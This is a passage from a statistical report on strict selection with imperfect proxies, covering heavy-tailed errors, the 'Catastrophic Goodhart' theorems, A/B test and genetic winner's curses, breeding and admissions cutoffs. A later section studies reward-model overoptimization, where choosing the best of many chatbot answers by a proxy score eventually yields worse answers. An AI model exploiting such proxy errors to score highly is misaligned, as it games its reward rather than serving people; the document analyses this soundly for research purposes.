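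The gains can level off even when the error is log-concave. In the earlier example of lucky breaks, the error was exponential, which is log-concave, yet expected ability never rose more than 1 standard deviation above the mean.

### A hundred marking mistakes

Stricter selection can backfire. Suppose 10,000 candidates have normally distributed abilities with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A test measures 9,900 of them perfectly. For the other 100, picked at random, a clerical mistake adds 10 standard deviations to the score.

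The mistakes are independent of ability, and the correlation between score and ability is 0.71. The table's last column gives results for a normal error with the same correlation. All of these figures are calculated.

| Fraction kept | Candidates with a mistaken score | Average ability | Average ability, normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 of 1,000 | 1.62 | 1.24 |
| 5% | 100 of 500 | 1.72 | 1.46 |
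| 2% | 100 of 200 | 1.33 | 1.72 |
| 1% | 100 of 100 | about 0 | 1.89 |
| 0.1% | 10 of 10 | 1.73 | 2.38 |

All 100 candidates with mistaken scores rank above nearly everyone else, so they stay in the selected group as the cutoff rises. Their average ability is zero, but they do little harm when the top 10% are selected because they make up only a tenth of the group. When only the top 1% are selected, they make up the whole group, so its average ability falls to zero.

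Narrowing a group raises its average only if the people who drop out are below that average. Here, the group's average ability peaks at 1.72, when the selector keeps about the top 5.2%. Candidates at the cutoff then also have an ability of 1.72. A stricter cutoff removes people who are more able than the group as a whole, while candidates of average ability stay in because of their extra 10 points.

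Average ability rises again when fewer than 1% are selected, because everyone still in the group has the same error. Their scores differ only because their abilities differ, so the test ranks them perfectly. The top 10 of these 100 are the ablest 10 of a random hundred, so they are well above average but much less able than the ablest 10 of the 10,000.

The recovery depends on there being no larger mistakes. Suppose that in a much bigger population, one candidate in 10,000 mistakenly received an extra 100 standard deviations, one in a million received an extra 1,000, and so on. Average ability would drop to about zero each time the selector kept only the people with the next larger mistake, and would recover in between, without ever settling. With a smooth heavy tail, there is always a larger mistake that is not much rarer than the last, so the recovery need not happen at all.

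### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that strict selection can end up achieving nothing. Their paper is mainly about training AI systems on imperfect scores, but one theorem concerns a plain cutoff. The argument first appeared in the 2023 posts already used in this report. The theorem has four conditions.

The target and the error must be independent, and the target must have a finite mean. The error must be subexponential, which means that for two independent errors X₁ and X₂,

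P(X₁ + X₂ > x)/P(X₁ > x) → 2 as x → ∞

In other words, when two such errors add up to something huge, it is almost always because one of them is huge, not because both are fairly large. Lognormal and power-law errors behave this way. The condition is slightly stronger than having a heavy tail. Finally, the target's upper tail must be lighter than the error's by more than a factor of t, so that for some p > 1,

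tᵖ × P(V > t)/P(X > t) → 0 as t → ∞

The conclusion is that

E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V]

Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart". The term suggests more damage than the theorem establishes, because the selected group's average target value ends up equal to the whole population's, not below it. The selector loses all the gain that milder selection would have produced, along with the effort spent on selecting.

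The proof divides the cases above the cutoff into four regions by target value. The boundaries depend on a quantity h that grows with the cutoff, but much more slowly.

The first region contains cases with a target below −h. These cases are rare before selection and need larger errors than all other cases to pass, so they hardly affect the average.

In the second region, which contains almost the whole population, the target lies between −h and h. At a very high cutoff, every case in this region needs an enormous error to pass, and the tail of the error distribution is so flat that they all have nearly the same chance of passing. The cases from this region that pass therefore have nearly the same distribution of targets as the population.

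The third region contains targets between h and t − h. Passing in this region requires both a large target and a large error, which is much less likely than a single huge error.

In the fourth region, the target is above t − h, so it almost reaches the cutoff by itself. Such cases are rare, but each has a target value of about t or more, so they could raise the average substantially. They contribute roughly t times P(V > t)/P(X > t), which is why the theorem requires the target's tail to be lighter than X's by more than a factor of t.

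As the cutoff rises, the selected group's average target value can approach the population mean slowly. If the target has a standard deviation of 1 and the error follows the power law in the first table, the group's average is roughly 3/t above the mean at a high cutoff t, or about 0.3 at a cutoff of 10 and 0.03 at a cutoff of 100.

A second theorem in the paper gives conditions for the opposite result. Suppose the target and the error are independent, the target has a finite mean and no upper limit, and the error's tail satisfies

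P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) → 0 as t → ∞

Under this condition, the average target value of the selected cases grows without limit. Normal errors satisfy it, but exponential errors do not, because their ratio stays constant.

The proof compares cases whose targets are below some level with cases whose targets are more than one point above it. The second group can pass with an error at least one point smaller. As selection gets stricter, these smaller errors become overwhelmingly more common than the errors required for the first group to pass, so the first group's share of the selection shrinks toward zero. This holds for every level, so the average target among selected cases increases without limit.

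Stricter selection can keep helping even when the target's tail is much lighter than the error's. If both are normal and the error has a hundred times the target's standard deviation, the average target still grows without limit, though very slowly.

Unlike log-concavity, this condition restricts only the distant tail of the error's distribution. It guarantees that the average eventually rises above any given level as the cutoff increases, but not that every increase raises it. An error that satisfies the condition can still make the average fall a long way before it recovers, as the marking mistakes did.

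### Which tail is heavier?

Heavy-tailed errors do no lasting harm if the target has a sufficiently heavier tail. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* notes that its first theorem then applies with the target and the error swapped. In the limit of stricter selection, the selected cases have ordinary errors, and the target accounts for nearly all of their extra proxy value.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyze the case where both the target and the error have power-law tails. They assume the density of the target falls as v^−γ and the density of the error as x^−β, so a smaller exponent means a heavier tail. Both exponents are above 3, which keeps the variances finite.

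If γ is smaller than β, the target has the heavier tail, and selecting more strictly makes the proxy better. The average target rises in proportion to the cutoff, and the correlation between proxy and target among the selected cases approaches 1.

If γ is larger than β, the error has the heavier tail, and the share of selected cases with an extreme target shrinks to zero as the cutoff rises. The average target can still grow, because the few extreme cases that remain have increasingly large target values. For example, if γ is 4.5 and β is 4, raising a high cutoff a hundredfold makes these cases ten times rarer within the selected group, but their target values are a hundred times larger, so their contribution to the average grows tenfold.

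The average falls back to the population mean only if γ exceeds β by more than 1, which matches the condition in the theorem of Kwa and colleagues. If γ exceeds β by a smaller amount, nearly all the choices would still be ordinary, which would be bad enough for a selector who wants every choice to be good. A venture investor who backs many companies might be content with that outcome.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang state that the correlation among the selected cases becomes negative whenever the error has the heavier tail. In their proof, they check the sign only for exponents that differ by more than 1. When the difference is smaller, their formulas give a positive correlation, which is consistent with the average still rising.

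### Should a selector stop at the top 49%?

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a practical limit. If the correlation between proxy and target is ρ, they warn that it can be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction than

√(1/ρ² − 1)

They put this at 49% for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. If this were a general rule, almost every competitive selection process would be too strict.

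The formula is the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the target's, assuming the error and target are independent. The warning is based on cases where the target is uniform (spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum) and the error has a long upper tail. Once the cutoff is high enough, even a candidate with the maximum target value needs a large positive error to pass, and any further rise in the cutoff increases the error required.

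With an exponential error, the average target then stops rising but doesn't fall. Candidates who pass exceed the cutoff by the same amount on average, whatever their ability, so scores within the selected group contain no information about the target. With a power-law error, the average falls. Candidates who needed more luck to pass tend to exceed the cutoff by more, so weaker candidates are overrepresented among the highest scores in the selected group.

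The table shows the calculated average target when the correlation is 0.9 and the target is spread evenly between 0 and 100. The power-law error has an exponent of 3.5, as in the paper's examples.

| Fraction kept | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 73.5 | 73.7 | 74.8 |
| 10% | 89.5 | 86.1 | 90.2 |
| 1% | 93.8 | 86.1 | 77.6 |
| 0.1% | 95.3 | 86.1 | 63.3 |

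In all of these cases, some cutoff stricter than the top 49% gives better candidates. With the exponential error, stricter selection keeps helping until about the top 14%, and with the power-law error until about the top 10%. Beyond that, stricter selection under the power-law error does so much harm that keeping the top 0.1% gives worse candidates than keeping the top 49%.

The suggested limit is too cautious partly because the paper mistakenly takes the variance of a uniform target between 0 and 1 to be 1. The variance is 1/12, so the error variance in the paper's uniform examples is 12 times as large, relative to the target variance, as the stated ratio implies.

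The limit has no basis when errors are normal, because the normal density is log-concave. If the target is also normal and its correlation with the proxy is 0.9, the top 49% on the proxy average 0.73 standard deviations above the mean on the target, while the top 1% average 2.40. A selector who obeyed the limit would give up more than two-thirds of the gain from selecting the top 1%.

The limit can even fail when the error has a power-law tail and the target has a lighter one. In one of the paper's examples, with exponents of 7 for the target and 3.5 for the error, the formula gives a limit of 1 in 256, but the average target doesn't start to fall until the selector keeps about one case in four million. Since the target has no maximum here, the selector runs out of good cases much later.

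A selector therefore can't use the correlation to decide when to stop. All three errors in the table have the same correlation with the target, but one never causes a decline, one causes a plateau and one causes a reversal.

### A second rise?

In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's computations for a uniform target with a lognormal error, the average target rises, falls and then rises again to a higher level than before as selection gets stricter. They compare this to "double descent" in machine learning, where a model's performance on new data improves, worsens and improves again. They have not proved that this pattern occurs, and they say that the computations were sometimes noisy because the probabilities were so small.

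The second rise can't last. A lognormal error is subexponential and a uniform target has no tail, so the theorem of Kwa and colleagues applies. The average target value must eventually return to the population mean as selection gets stricter.

The second rise is probably a rounding error. The tail of a lognormal distribution thins out faster and faster up to a point and more and more slowly after it, so by the earlier argument about dropouts, there should be one rise followed by one long fall. The paper calculates the chance of a large error by subtracting two nearly equal numbers. When that chance is below about one in 10¹⁶, a computer rounds the result to zero. Cases with high targets need smaller errors to pass, so they are rounded away last and seem to be the only ones left just before the calculation breaks down.

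### Errors that depend on the target

So far, this section has assumed that the error is independent of the target. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Kwa and colleagues say that this seems to be false in practice and give the example of research plans. More complicated plans may vary more in their true value and be harder to evaluate, so the plans with the most extreme true values would also have the largest errors. The reverse can happen too, since some excellent work, such as a formal mathematical proof, is easy to check.

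If target and error are jointly normal, dependence changes the size of the gains but usually not their direction. Majka and El-Mhamdi let the target have variance a, the error variance b, and the two a covariance of c. When both have a mean of zero, the average target at a high cutoff t is approximately

t × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

The assumption that the target varies more than the error makes a + c, the target's variance plus its covariance with the error, positive. The average target value therefore grows without limit as the cutoff rises. If the error varies more than the target and the covariance is negative enough, a + c is negative, and stricter selection lowers the average from the start. The overall correlation between proxy and target would then also be negative, so anyone who had checked it would know not to select high scores.

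Majka and El-Mhamdi describe negative covariance as good for the average target and positive covariance as bad for it. This is correct for a fixed cutoff, but the opposite is true for a school with a fixed number of places. In the earlier admissions example, the standard deviation was 80 for ability and 60 for the error. The table shows the effect of a correlation of −0.25, 0 or 0.25 between them.

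| Correlation of ability and error | Expected ability at a score of 700 | Average ability of the top 1% by score |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 637 | 659 |
| 0 | 628 | 671 |
| 0.25 | 623 | 682 |

Negative dependence compresses the scores, so a score of 700 is rarer and more impressive, but the test is worse at separating able applicants from weak ones. Positive dependence exaggerates the differences between applicants, which inflates high scores but helps the school rank people.

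Outside the normal case, stricter selection on an unbiased proxy with light-tailed errors can stop helping, even though independent errors of the same kind would do no harm. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the target is standard normal. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for people whose target is between −1 and 1, and zero for everyone else.

A recalculation shows that the average target of those selected is about 0.74 at a cutoff of 1 but only 0.32 at a cutoff of 4, and then rises slowly towards 1 as the cutoff increases further. The paper gives the limit as 0, which appears to be a mistake. Among people with targets between −1 and 1, those near 1 need the least luck to pass the cutoff, so they eventually far outnumber the others selected.

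If everyone's measurement had an independent error of the same typical size, the average quality of the people selected would have grown without limit as the cutoff rose. Measuring the best people more accurately made the selection worse because they lost their chance of a lucky error, while mediocre people kept theirs. At a high cutoff, nearly all the places therefore go to mediocre people.

### Can selection end up worse than random?

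If the error depends on the target, strict selection can also do worse than choosing at random, as with the earlier test that admitted only the weakest applicants. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* constructs an unbiased proxy for which the average target value among those selected falls without limit as the cutoff rises.

A simpler version of this construction uses a standard normal target. People with above-average targets have no error. Everyone else has an error of three times their distance below the mean, equally likely to be positive or negative, so someone with a target of −2 has a proxy score of either 4 or −8. The error averages zero at every target value, and the correlation between proxy and target is 0.43.

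Someone with a positive target needs a target of at least 4 to score 4, which is extremely rare. Someone with a negative target needs only to be 2 standard deviations below the mean and have a positive error. The highest scorers are therefore mostly the worst people:

| Cutoff | Fraction kept | Average target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 0.21 |
| 2 | 10% | −0.66 |
| 4 | 1.1% | −2.35 |

Selecting on this proxy with a lenient cutoff helps a little, but a stricter cutoff picks out some of the worst candidates. A selector who had tried only the lenient cutoff could not tell this from the results.

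In this example, the worst people have errors with a much larger variance, but the average target can fall without limit even without that difference. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove this by constructing a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every target value.

In one example, the target can't be above zero, and minus the target has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The error has a power-law tail that is heavier for worse cases, with an exponent that drops from 5 for the best cases towards 4 for the worst. At very high cutoffs, only the weight of the tail matters, so the selected cases get worse as the cutoff rises.

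However, the decline is very slow. If the error has a standard deviation of 1, the most common target value among cases above a cutoff of one million would be about −2.7, compared with a population average of −1. Fewer than one case in 10¹⁸ would pass that cutoff. No human institution selects this strictly, so the theorem matters mainly as proof that equal means and equal variances do not guarantee safety.

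Ordinarily, one would expect a lighter-tailed error to do less harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a case in which it appears to do more. The target has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so its lowest possible value is zero, and cases with a low target tend to have large errors. Taken over all cases, the error has a power-law tail with exponent b and a minimum of η. The average target above a high cutoff t is approximately

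(η/t)^(b − 1)

This shrinks towards zero, the worst possible outcome, and it shrinks faster when b is larger, which means that the tail is lighter.

But the comparison holds the cutoff fixed, and fewer cases reach it when the tail is lighter. In this model, the fraction of cases above a high cutoff is also approximately (η/t)^(b − 1), so the top fraction p has an average target of about p, whatever the exponent. A lighter tail therefore does no extra harm when the selector keeps a fixed and sufficiently small fraction. Changing the exponent stretches or compresses the errors without changing their order, and at the very top, that order determines which cases are selected.

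The damage occurs because candidates with low target values tend to have large errors in their proxy scores. This is plausible wherever weak candidates have more to gain from an unusual error than strong ones do.

### Taking the highest proxy value

Garrabrant's advice to choose the option with the highest proxy value is sound if either the error is independent of the target and has a log-concave density, or the proxy and target are jointly normal and positively correlated.

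The highest scorer among the 10,000 candidates would be the ablest of the 100 with mistaken scores, whose ability would average about 2.5. The highest scorer among the other 9,900 would average about 3.9. A selector who knew that the mistakes added 10 points could subtract 10 from every score that was obviously too high and find the ablest person in the whole pool. A selector who knew only that scores above 6 were suspicious could ignore those candidates and still do better than by choosing the highest scorer.

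The selector should choose the option with the highest expected target value given its score. When that isn't the highest-scoring option, finding it requires some knowledge of the proxy's extreme errors, and ordinary cases provide little information about them.

A selector who can observe some outcomes can test the current cutoff without knowing the error's distribution, by comparing the people just above it with everyone else who passed. If those near the cutoff do worse on average, raising it slightly will help. If they do better, the cutoff is already too high, at least compared with a slightly lower one. This check can't show whether average outcomes would improve again at higher cutoffs, as they do below 1% in the example.

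Combining several proxies also helps, depending on the method. El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that averaging proxies reduces the typical error, but the average is still as heavy-tailed as the most heavy-tailed proxy. They suggest using robust statistics, which limit the influence of extreme values.

For example, suppose three examiners mark all 10,000 candidates, and each independently adds 10 points to a random 1% of the scores. If the selector averages the three marks and keeps the top 1%, the selected group's average ability is about 1.09, since a single mistake still adds 3.3 points to a candidate's averaged mark. If the selector uses the middle mark instead, a mistake matters only when two examiners make it on the same candidate. This happens to about three candidates in the pool, and the top 1% have an average ability of about 2.59, close to the 2.67 that perfect measurement would give.

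The middle mark works this well only because the examiners make their mistakes independently. If all three overrated the same candidates, the middle mark would still include the extra 10 points.

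## What has been observed under strong selection?

Regression to the mean explains most of the drop when geneticists retest their strongest findings, and probably much of the drop in online experiments. When researchers used an AI scoring model to pick the best of up to 60,000 answers, stricter selection eventually made the chosen answers worse. Regression to the mean does not explain this decline, which can't happen when the target and the error are independent and normal.

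### Selective breeding

The breeder's equation predicts how much one generation of selection will change a herd or a crop:

response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is the chosen parents' average minus the population's average, and the response is the same difference for their offspring. Heritability is the share of the variance in a trait due to genetic effects that parents pass on. The breeder's equation is the straight-line formula from the normal case, with heritability in place of reliability. The proxy is an animal's own measurement, and the target is the part of it that its offspring inherit on average. In Galton's data, children were on average two-thirds as far from the population average as their parents, which implies a heritability of two-thirds if genes are the only reason relatives resemble each other.

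Suppose lambs' weights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 kg and a heritability of 0.3. Breeding from the heaviest 10% gives a selection differential of 1.755 × 5 = 8.8 kg and a response of 2.6 kg.

Ten such generations would add 26 kg only if the heritability and the standard deviation stayed the same. Selection changes both by making the favoured gene variants more common, which eventually leaves less variation to select from. The relationship between proxy and target therefore changes over many generations, so a breeding programme tests the regression formula one generation at a time.

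### Online experiments

In an A/B test, a company shows a new feature to a random group of users and compares them with users who don't see it. The target is the feature's real effect, and the proxy is the estimated effect. Companies launch the features with the best estimates, so the estimates for launched features tend to overstate their real effects. Researchers in this field call this overstatement the winner's curse.

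The size of the overestimate depends mainly on the test's power, the chance that it will detect a real effect. When power is low, an estimate reaches significance only if random error raises it substantially. Suppose the errors are normal and a company launches a feature only if its estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. At 80% power, the launched features' estimates are too high by about 13% on average. At 50% power they are too high by 41%, and at 17% power they are about two and a half times the real effect.

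*Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (Vermeer, Kohavi and colleagues, 2026) retested four popular design changes, including rounded buttons and faster pages, in eight experiments with a median of 2.4 million users. All eight estimates were substantially smaller than the effects others had claimed. Only two were statistically significant in the expected direction, and one was significant in the opposite direction. Even these experiments were too small to detect changes in revenue per user, so the researchers measured outcomes such as clicks and additions to shopping carts.

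Vermeer and colleagues think that many of the original experiments had power below 50%. If so, by the calculation above, selection alone would have inflated the significant results by more than 41%. But they also acknowledge that some design changes may work better under certain conditions, so comparing old and new estimates can't separate chance from a real difference between websites.

*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) calls large-scale replications "prohibitively expensive" and proposes a statistical correction instead. Kessler, in *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, applied a simpler correction to Amazon's A/B tests from 2023. It assumes that real effects are normally distributed and replaces each estimate with its posterior mean. This cut the estimated total benefit of the launched features to 41% of the original estimate. One product group kept 58% of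 its claimed benefit and another kept only 20%, so the correction also changed which teams appeared to contribute most.

These figures depend on the assumed distribution of real effects. Kessler simulated real effects with heavier tails than the correction assumed, or a different standard deviation. The corrected total was still closer to the truth than the raw total, unless the company assumed less than half the true standard deviation. Kessler did not retest the launched features, so the 41% is the predicted shrinkage. Vermeer and colleagues observed shrinkage but had not predicted its size.

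### Genetic associations

Geneticists have both predictions and retests. A genome-wide association study tests up to several million genetic variants, places where people's DNA differs, for links with a trait. Researchers usually count a link only if chance alone would produce one at least that strong in fewer than 1 in 20 million tests. They then retest those links in a second group of people.

*The projack* discusses ten of the strongest variants from a study that tested 480,000 genetic variants in 1,350 people with psoriasis and 1,400 without it. In a second study, with 5,000 people in each group, the odds ratios for all ten were closer to 1, which would mean no link to psoriasis. The strongest link, with an odds ratio of 2.78, weakened comparatively little.

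Palmer and Pe'er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, tested whether regression predicts how many findings replicate. They collected 100 papers that had retested a total of 1,652 independent findings. If the original estimates had been accurate, 1,498 of the findings should have reached significance at the 5% level when retested, but only 793 did. Correcting each estimate for having passed a threshold lowered the prediction to 888. Selection therefore accounted for about 87% of the shortfall.

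Palmer and Pe'er traced the rest to two problems. Many papers reported the largest number of people in the second study instead of the number tested for each variant, which made the retests look more powerful than they were. Other papers retested their findings in people of different ancestry. Among the 39 papers with neither problem, the correction predicted 458 replications, and 457 occurred. Under a stricter standard of replication, it predicted 316, and 304 occurred. Random subsets of the findings with similar power did not fit as well. When they used the largest sample size instead of the number tested for each variant in the same 39 papers, the predictions no longer matched the results.

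Ancestry matters because the variant that passes the threshold is often not the one that affects the trait. It may only be a neighbour that people tend to inherit along with the causal variant, and how often the two occur together differs between populations. In those papers, the relationship between proxy and target itself changed between the two studies.

The near-perfect match between 458 and 457 may be partly luck. According to *Power, false discovery rate and Winner's Curse in eQTL studies*, the type of correction that Palmer and Pe'er used tends to overcorrect, especially in small samples. This would make the predicted number of replications too low, so the match could hide a small shortfall in replications that has another cause.

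Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Accurate modeling of replication rates in genome-wide association studies*, show how such a cause can enter the formula. They divide each estimate by its standard error and assume that the real effects are normal, with a variance of g in these units. If both studies are the same size, the expected second result is

g/(g + 1) × first result

This is the straight-line formula again, where the 1 is the variance from sampling error. It fitted one large study of height well. But in a study of height in African American women, only 18% of the variants replicated, and most of the replication results fell outside the range the formula predicted. Zou and colleagues then added a variance c for confounding (distortions specific to the first study), which changes the multiplier to g/(g + c + 1). This version fitted both studies.

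Suppose g is 1.8 and a variant's first result is 6 standard errors above zero. The expected second result is 3.9 standard errors without confounding, and 2.3 if confounding varies as much as the real effects. Confounding is part of the error, so the larger drop is still regression to the mean. It is a mistake to calculate a proxy's reliability from sampling error alone, which is the only part of the error that can be estimated from a study's size.

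### Do the strongest findings shrink the most?

*Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* compares effect estimates from two data sets for each of several traits. This can show how much the effects shrank, which counts of replications can't. The data sets come from the UK Biobank, a large British health database, and each served once as the original study and once as the retest. The table gives the share of variants selected in the original study whose estimated effect was smaller in the retest. It covers the usual strict selection threshold and one 10,000 times looser.

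| Original study | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index, first set | 71% | 84% |
| Body mass index, second set | 80% | 85% |
| Height, first set | 64% | 69% |
| Height, second set | 68% | 72% |

The observed shares are lower under the strict threshold in all four rows. If real effects were normally distributed, the shares should be higher, because the expected drop would grow in proportion to the first result while the random variation around it stayed the same. Lower shares would be expected if most variants have almost no effect and a few have large ones, because extreme results are more trustworthy when the target is heavy-tailed. The psoriasis variant's small drop also fits this explanation, though a single variant is weak evidence.

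Neighbouring variants complicate this because they share errors as well as effects. For type 2 diabetes, 31 variants passed the strict threshold in one data set, and only two had smaller effects in the retest. In the other data set, 76 variants passed and all had smaller effects. After the researchers removed overlapping variants, only two remained in the first data set and four in the second. They suggest having at least 30 independent findings before relying on a correction.

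For height and body mass index, which had many more winning estimates, the best correction tested reduced the squared error of those estimates by about 40% on average. It simulates new estimates around the observed ones to measure how much selection inflates the top-ranked estimates. Corrections that use only the threshold, like the one Palmer and Pe'er used, did much worse, and one of them more than tripled the squared error in the first height data set. Regression is clearly present in these data, but correcting for it well requires information about how the real effects vary.

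### The best of 60,000 answers

Companies that build chatbots often train a reward model, an AI model that scores answers by how much people would like them. It learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers to the same question and the reward model picks the one with the highest score.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI studied strong selection on a proxy in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its score as the target. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and trained smaller reward models on these labels to serve as proxies. They could then measure the target value of any answer that a proxy selected.

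They measured the strictness of selection by

d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

which is 1.9 for the best of 100, 2.4 for the best of 1,000 and 3.2 for the best of 60,000. The average gold score of the selected answers, relative to unselected ones, followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The researchers chose this formula from data up to the best of 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to the best of 60,000.

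The curve rises to a peak at d = α/2β and falls back to zero at twice that distance. For example, if results peaked when selecting the best of 100, selecting the best of about 5 million would remove all the benefit, assuming the formula still held there.

Regression in the normal case would instead make the graph of R against d almost a straight line, with β close to zero. The highest of n normal scores averages about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean per unit of d, and this ratio hardly changes between n = 10 and n = 60,000. The target would rise by a constant fraction of that. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute part of the gap between proxy and gold scores to regression, and most of the downward bend to the extremal type of Goodhart's law. This division is approximate, because the proxy scores didn't follow a straight line exactly either.

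Because the target fell, the researchers concluded that either the errors violated the assumptions of their proof that the target keeps rising, or another type of Goodhart effect was at work. The result on log-concave errors implies that, for at least some questions, the error either depended on the target or did not have a log-concave density.

Their preferred explanation is that the proxy scores answers unlike those it was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training examples, the proxy would learn to reward length and keep rewarding it past the point where extra length helps. Proxies with more parameters had a smaller β, which fits this explanation, since a better model should generalize better to unusual answers.

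In best-of-n selection, the relationship between proxy and target does not change as n grows, because every answer comes from the same language model. Stricter selection only reaches answers so rare that the proxy had little training on them. The study also tested reinforcement learning, which changes the population of answers as well, because it trains the language model itself to produce high-scoring ones. The gold score still rose and then fell.

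One of the study's examples also shows the limits of the gold model. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers by proxy score was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a nonsensical answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The experiment therefore measures how well small reward models approximate a larger one, and people might have judged the answers differently. All the models belonged to the GPT-3 series, which is several generations old.

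### Are the errors heavy-tailed?

Heavy-tailed errors could explain the fall, since they can eventually cancel all the gains from selection. Kwa and colleagues looked for them in two publicly available reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of random text with each model and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat.

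The small model's scores for random text and Starling's scores for the chatbot's texts were approximately normal. Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous, with heavier tails than a normal distribution and one outlier. The researchers give this case less weight because nobody uses a reward model to choose between random strings.

Sampling rarely finds extreme cases, so the study also included a search for texts that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chatbot's texts, and the chatbot would almost never have written it. For the scores to be heavy-tailed, texts the chatbot was much more likely to write would have needed much higher scores.

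These tests measured the proxy's scores, not its errors. Light-tailed scores are good evidence of light-tailed errors, because an independent heavy-tailed error would normally make the scores heavy-tailed too. But 16,000 texts provide little evidence about errors that occur less than once in 16,000 answers, and the OpenAI experiment selected more strictly than one in 16,000.

Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors in the OpenAI experiment probably depended on the target. For instance, the features that earn an answer an undeservedly high score might also make it worse. As alternatives, they mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier-tailed errors than the public ones, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the public ones too.

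Independent, light-tailed errors could also have caused the fall. Their argument for dependence assumes that such errors would have prevented it, but their theorem only guarantees that the target improves in the end. The hundred marking mistakes were independent and limited in size, yet they made average ability fall a long way before it recovered. A reward model that occasionally gives a large bonus to a random answer could produce a similar fall within the best of 60,000. Researchers could distinguish these explanations with the gold-model design, which provides both scores for every answer. They could subtract one score from the other to see how large the errors get and whether they are larger for bad answers.

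## What does an admissions cutoff on a test score do?

An admissions cutoff on a test score admits some applicants whose ability is below the school's standard and rejects others who meet it. Raising the cutoff reduces mistaken admissions but increases mistaken rejections, and only better measurement reduces both. If the test measures one group of applicants less precisely than another, a high cutoff also admits too many people from the less precisely measured group.

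### Mistaken admissions and mistaken rejections

In the earlier admissions example, scores have a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. The standard deviation is 80 for ability and 60 for the error. Suppose 10,000 people apply and the school wants students with an ability of at least 600. About 1,060 applicants qualify. The table shows the calculated results of four cutoffs.

| Cutoff | Admitted | Admitted but below the standard | Rejected but above the standard |
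|---|---|---|---|
| 550 | 3,085 | 2,129 | 100 |
| 600 | 1,587 | 839 | 309 |
| 650 | 668 | 222 | 611 |
| 700 | 228 | 37 | 866 |

If a school wanted students with an ability of at least 600 and set the cutoff at 600, more than half of the students it admitted would have an ability below 600. An applicant who scores exactly 600 has an expected ability of 564 and a 23% chance of meeting the standard.

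The total number of mistakes is lowest at a cutoff of 656, where expected ability is 600 and an applicant is equally likely to be above or below the standard. A school that considers admitting an unprepared student three times as bad as rejecting a capable one should admit only applicants with at least a 75% chance of meeting the standard, which means a cutoff of 707. If it instead considers rejecting a capable student three times as bad, the cutoff should be 606.

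This assumes that the school has room for everyone who passes. If the number of places is fixed, the numbers of mistaken admissions and mistaken rejections rise and fall together, because mistaken admissions minus mistaken rejections always equals the number of places minus the number of capable applicants.

Most mistakes involve applicants near the cutoff. With a cutoff of 650, five-sixths of the people admitted by mistake scored less than 50 points above it, and half of those rejected by mistake scored less than 50 points below it. The chance of meeting the standard is 89% for someone who scores 750, close to 50% for someone who scores 650, and 8% for someone who scores 550.

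The applicants misclassified at this cutoff also tend to have abilities near the standard. Those admitted by mistake have an average ability of 566, and those rejected by mistake average about 628. Each mistake therefore harms the school less than one might expect from the number of mistakes alone, though a mistaken rejection may matter more to the applicant.

### The Taylor–Russell tables

Employers have long faced the same problem. *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests* (Taylor and Russell, 1939) gives tables of the share of selected people who will be satisfactory. That share depends on the correlation between test and performance, the fraction of applicants selected, and the share who would be satisfactory if applicants were selected without the test.

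Take a correlation of 0.5, with half of the applicants capable and 10% admitted. An applicant who scores u standard deviations above the mean has an expected target value of 0.5u, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.5²) = 0.866 around it. The chance that this applicant is in the better half is therefore

Φ(0.5u/0.866) = Φ(0.577u)

where Φ is the share of the standard normal curve below a given point. The chance is 77% at the cutoff, where u is 1.28, and 88% for someone 2 standard deviations above the mean. Averaged over everyone admitted, it is 84%, which is the figure in the table.

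A test with a correlation of 0.5 raises the success rate here from 50% to 84%. A perfect test would raise it to 100%, so this one achieves 68% of the possible improvement. Taylor and Russell wanted to correct the pessimism about such tests, which they thought was unwarranted. Psychologists at the time often judged a test by how much it reduced the error in predicting an individual's performance, and by that measure a correlation of 0.5 was only 13% as good as a perfect one.

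The success rate also depends on how selective the employer can be. With the same test, the rate is 67% if the employer takes half of the applicants, 78% if it takes a fifth and 88% if it takes a twentieth. Taylor and Russell point out that this test is more useful to an employer who takes 20% of applicants than a perfect test is to one who takes 65%.

The result looks much worse when capable applicants are rare. If only 5% are capable, the same test and the same 10% intake give a success rate of 19%. Even a perfect test could reach only 50%, because there would be twice as many places as capable applicants.

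A success rate doesn't distinguish between someone who barely meets the standard and someone who far exceeds it. In the main example, with a correlation of 0.5, selecting on the test achieves 68% of the possible gain in the success rate but only 50% of the possible gain in average performance. A school that wants the most brilliant applicants should look at average performance instead.

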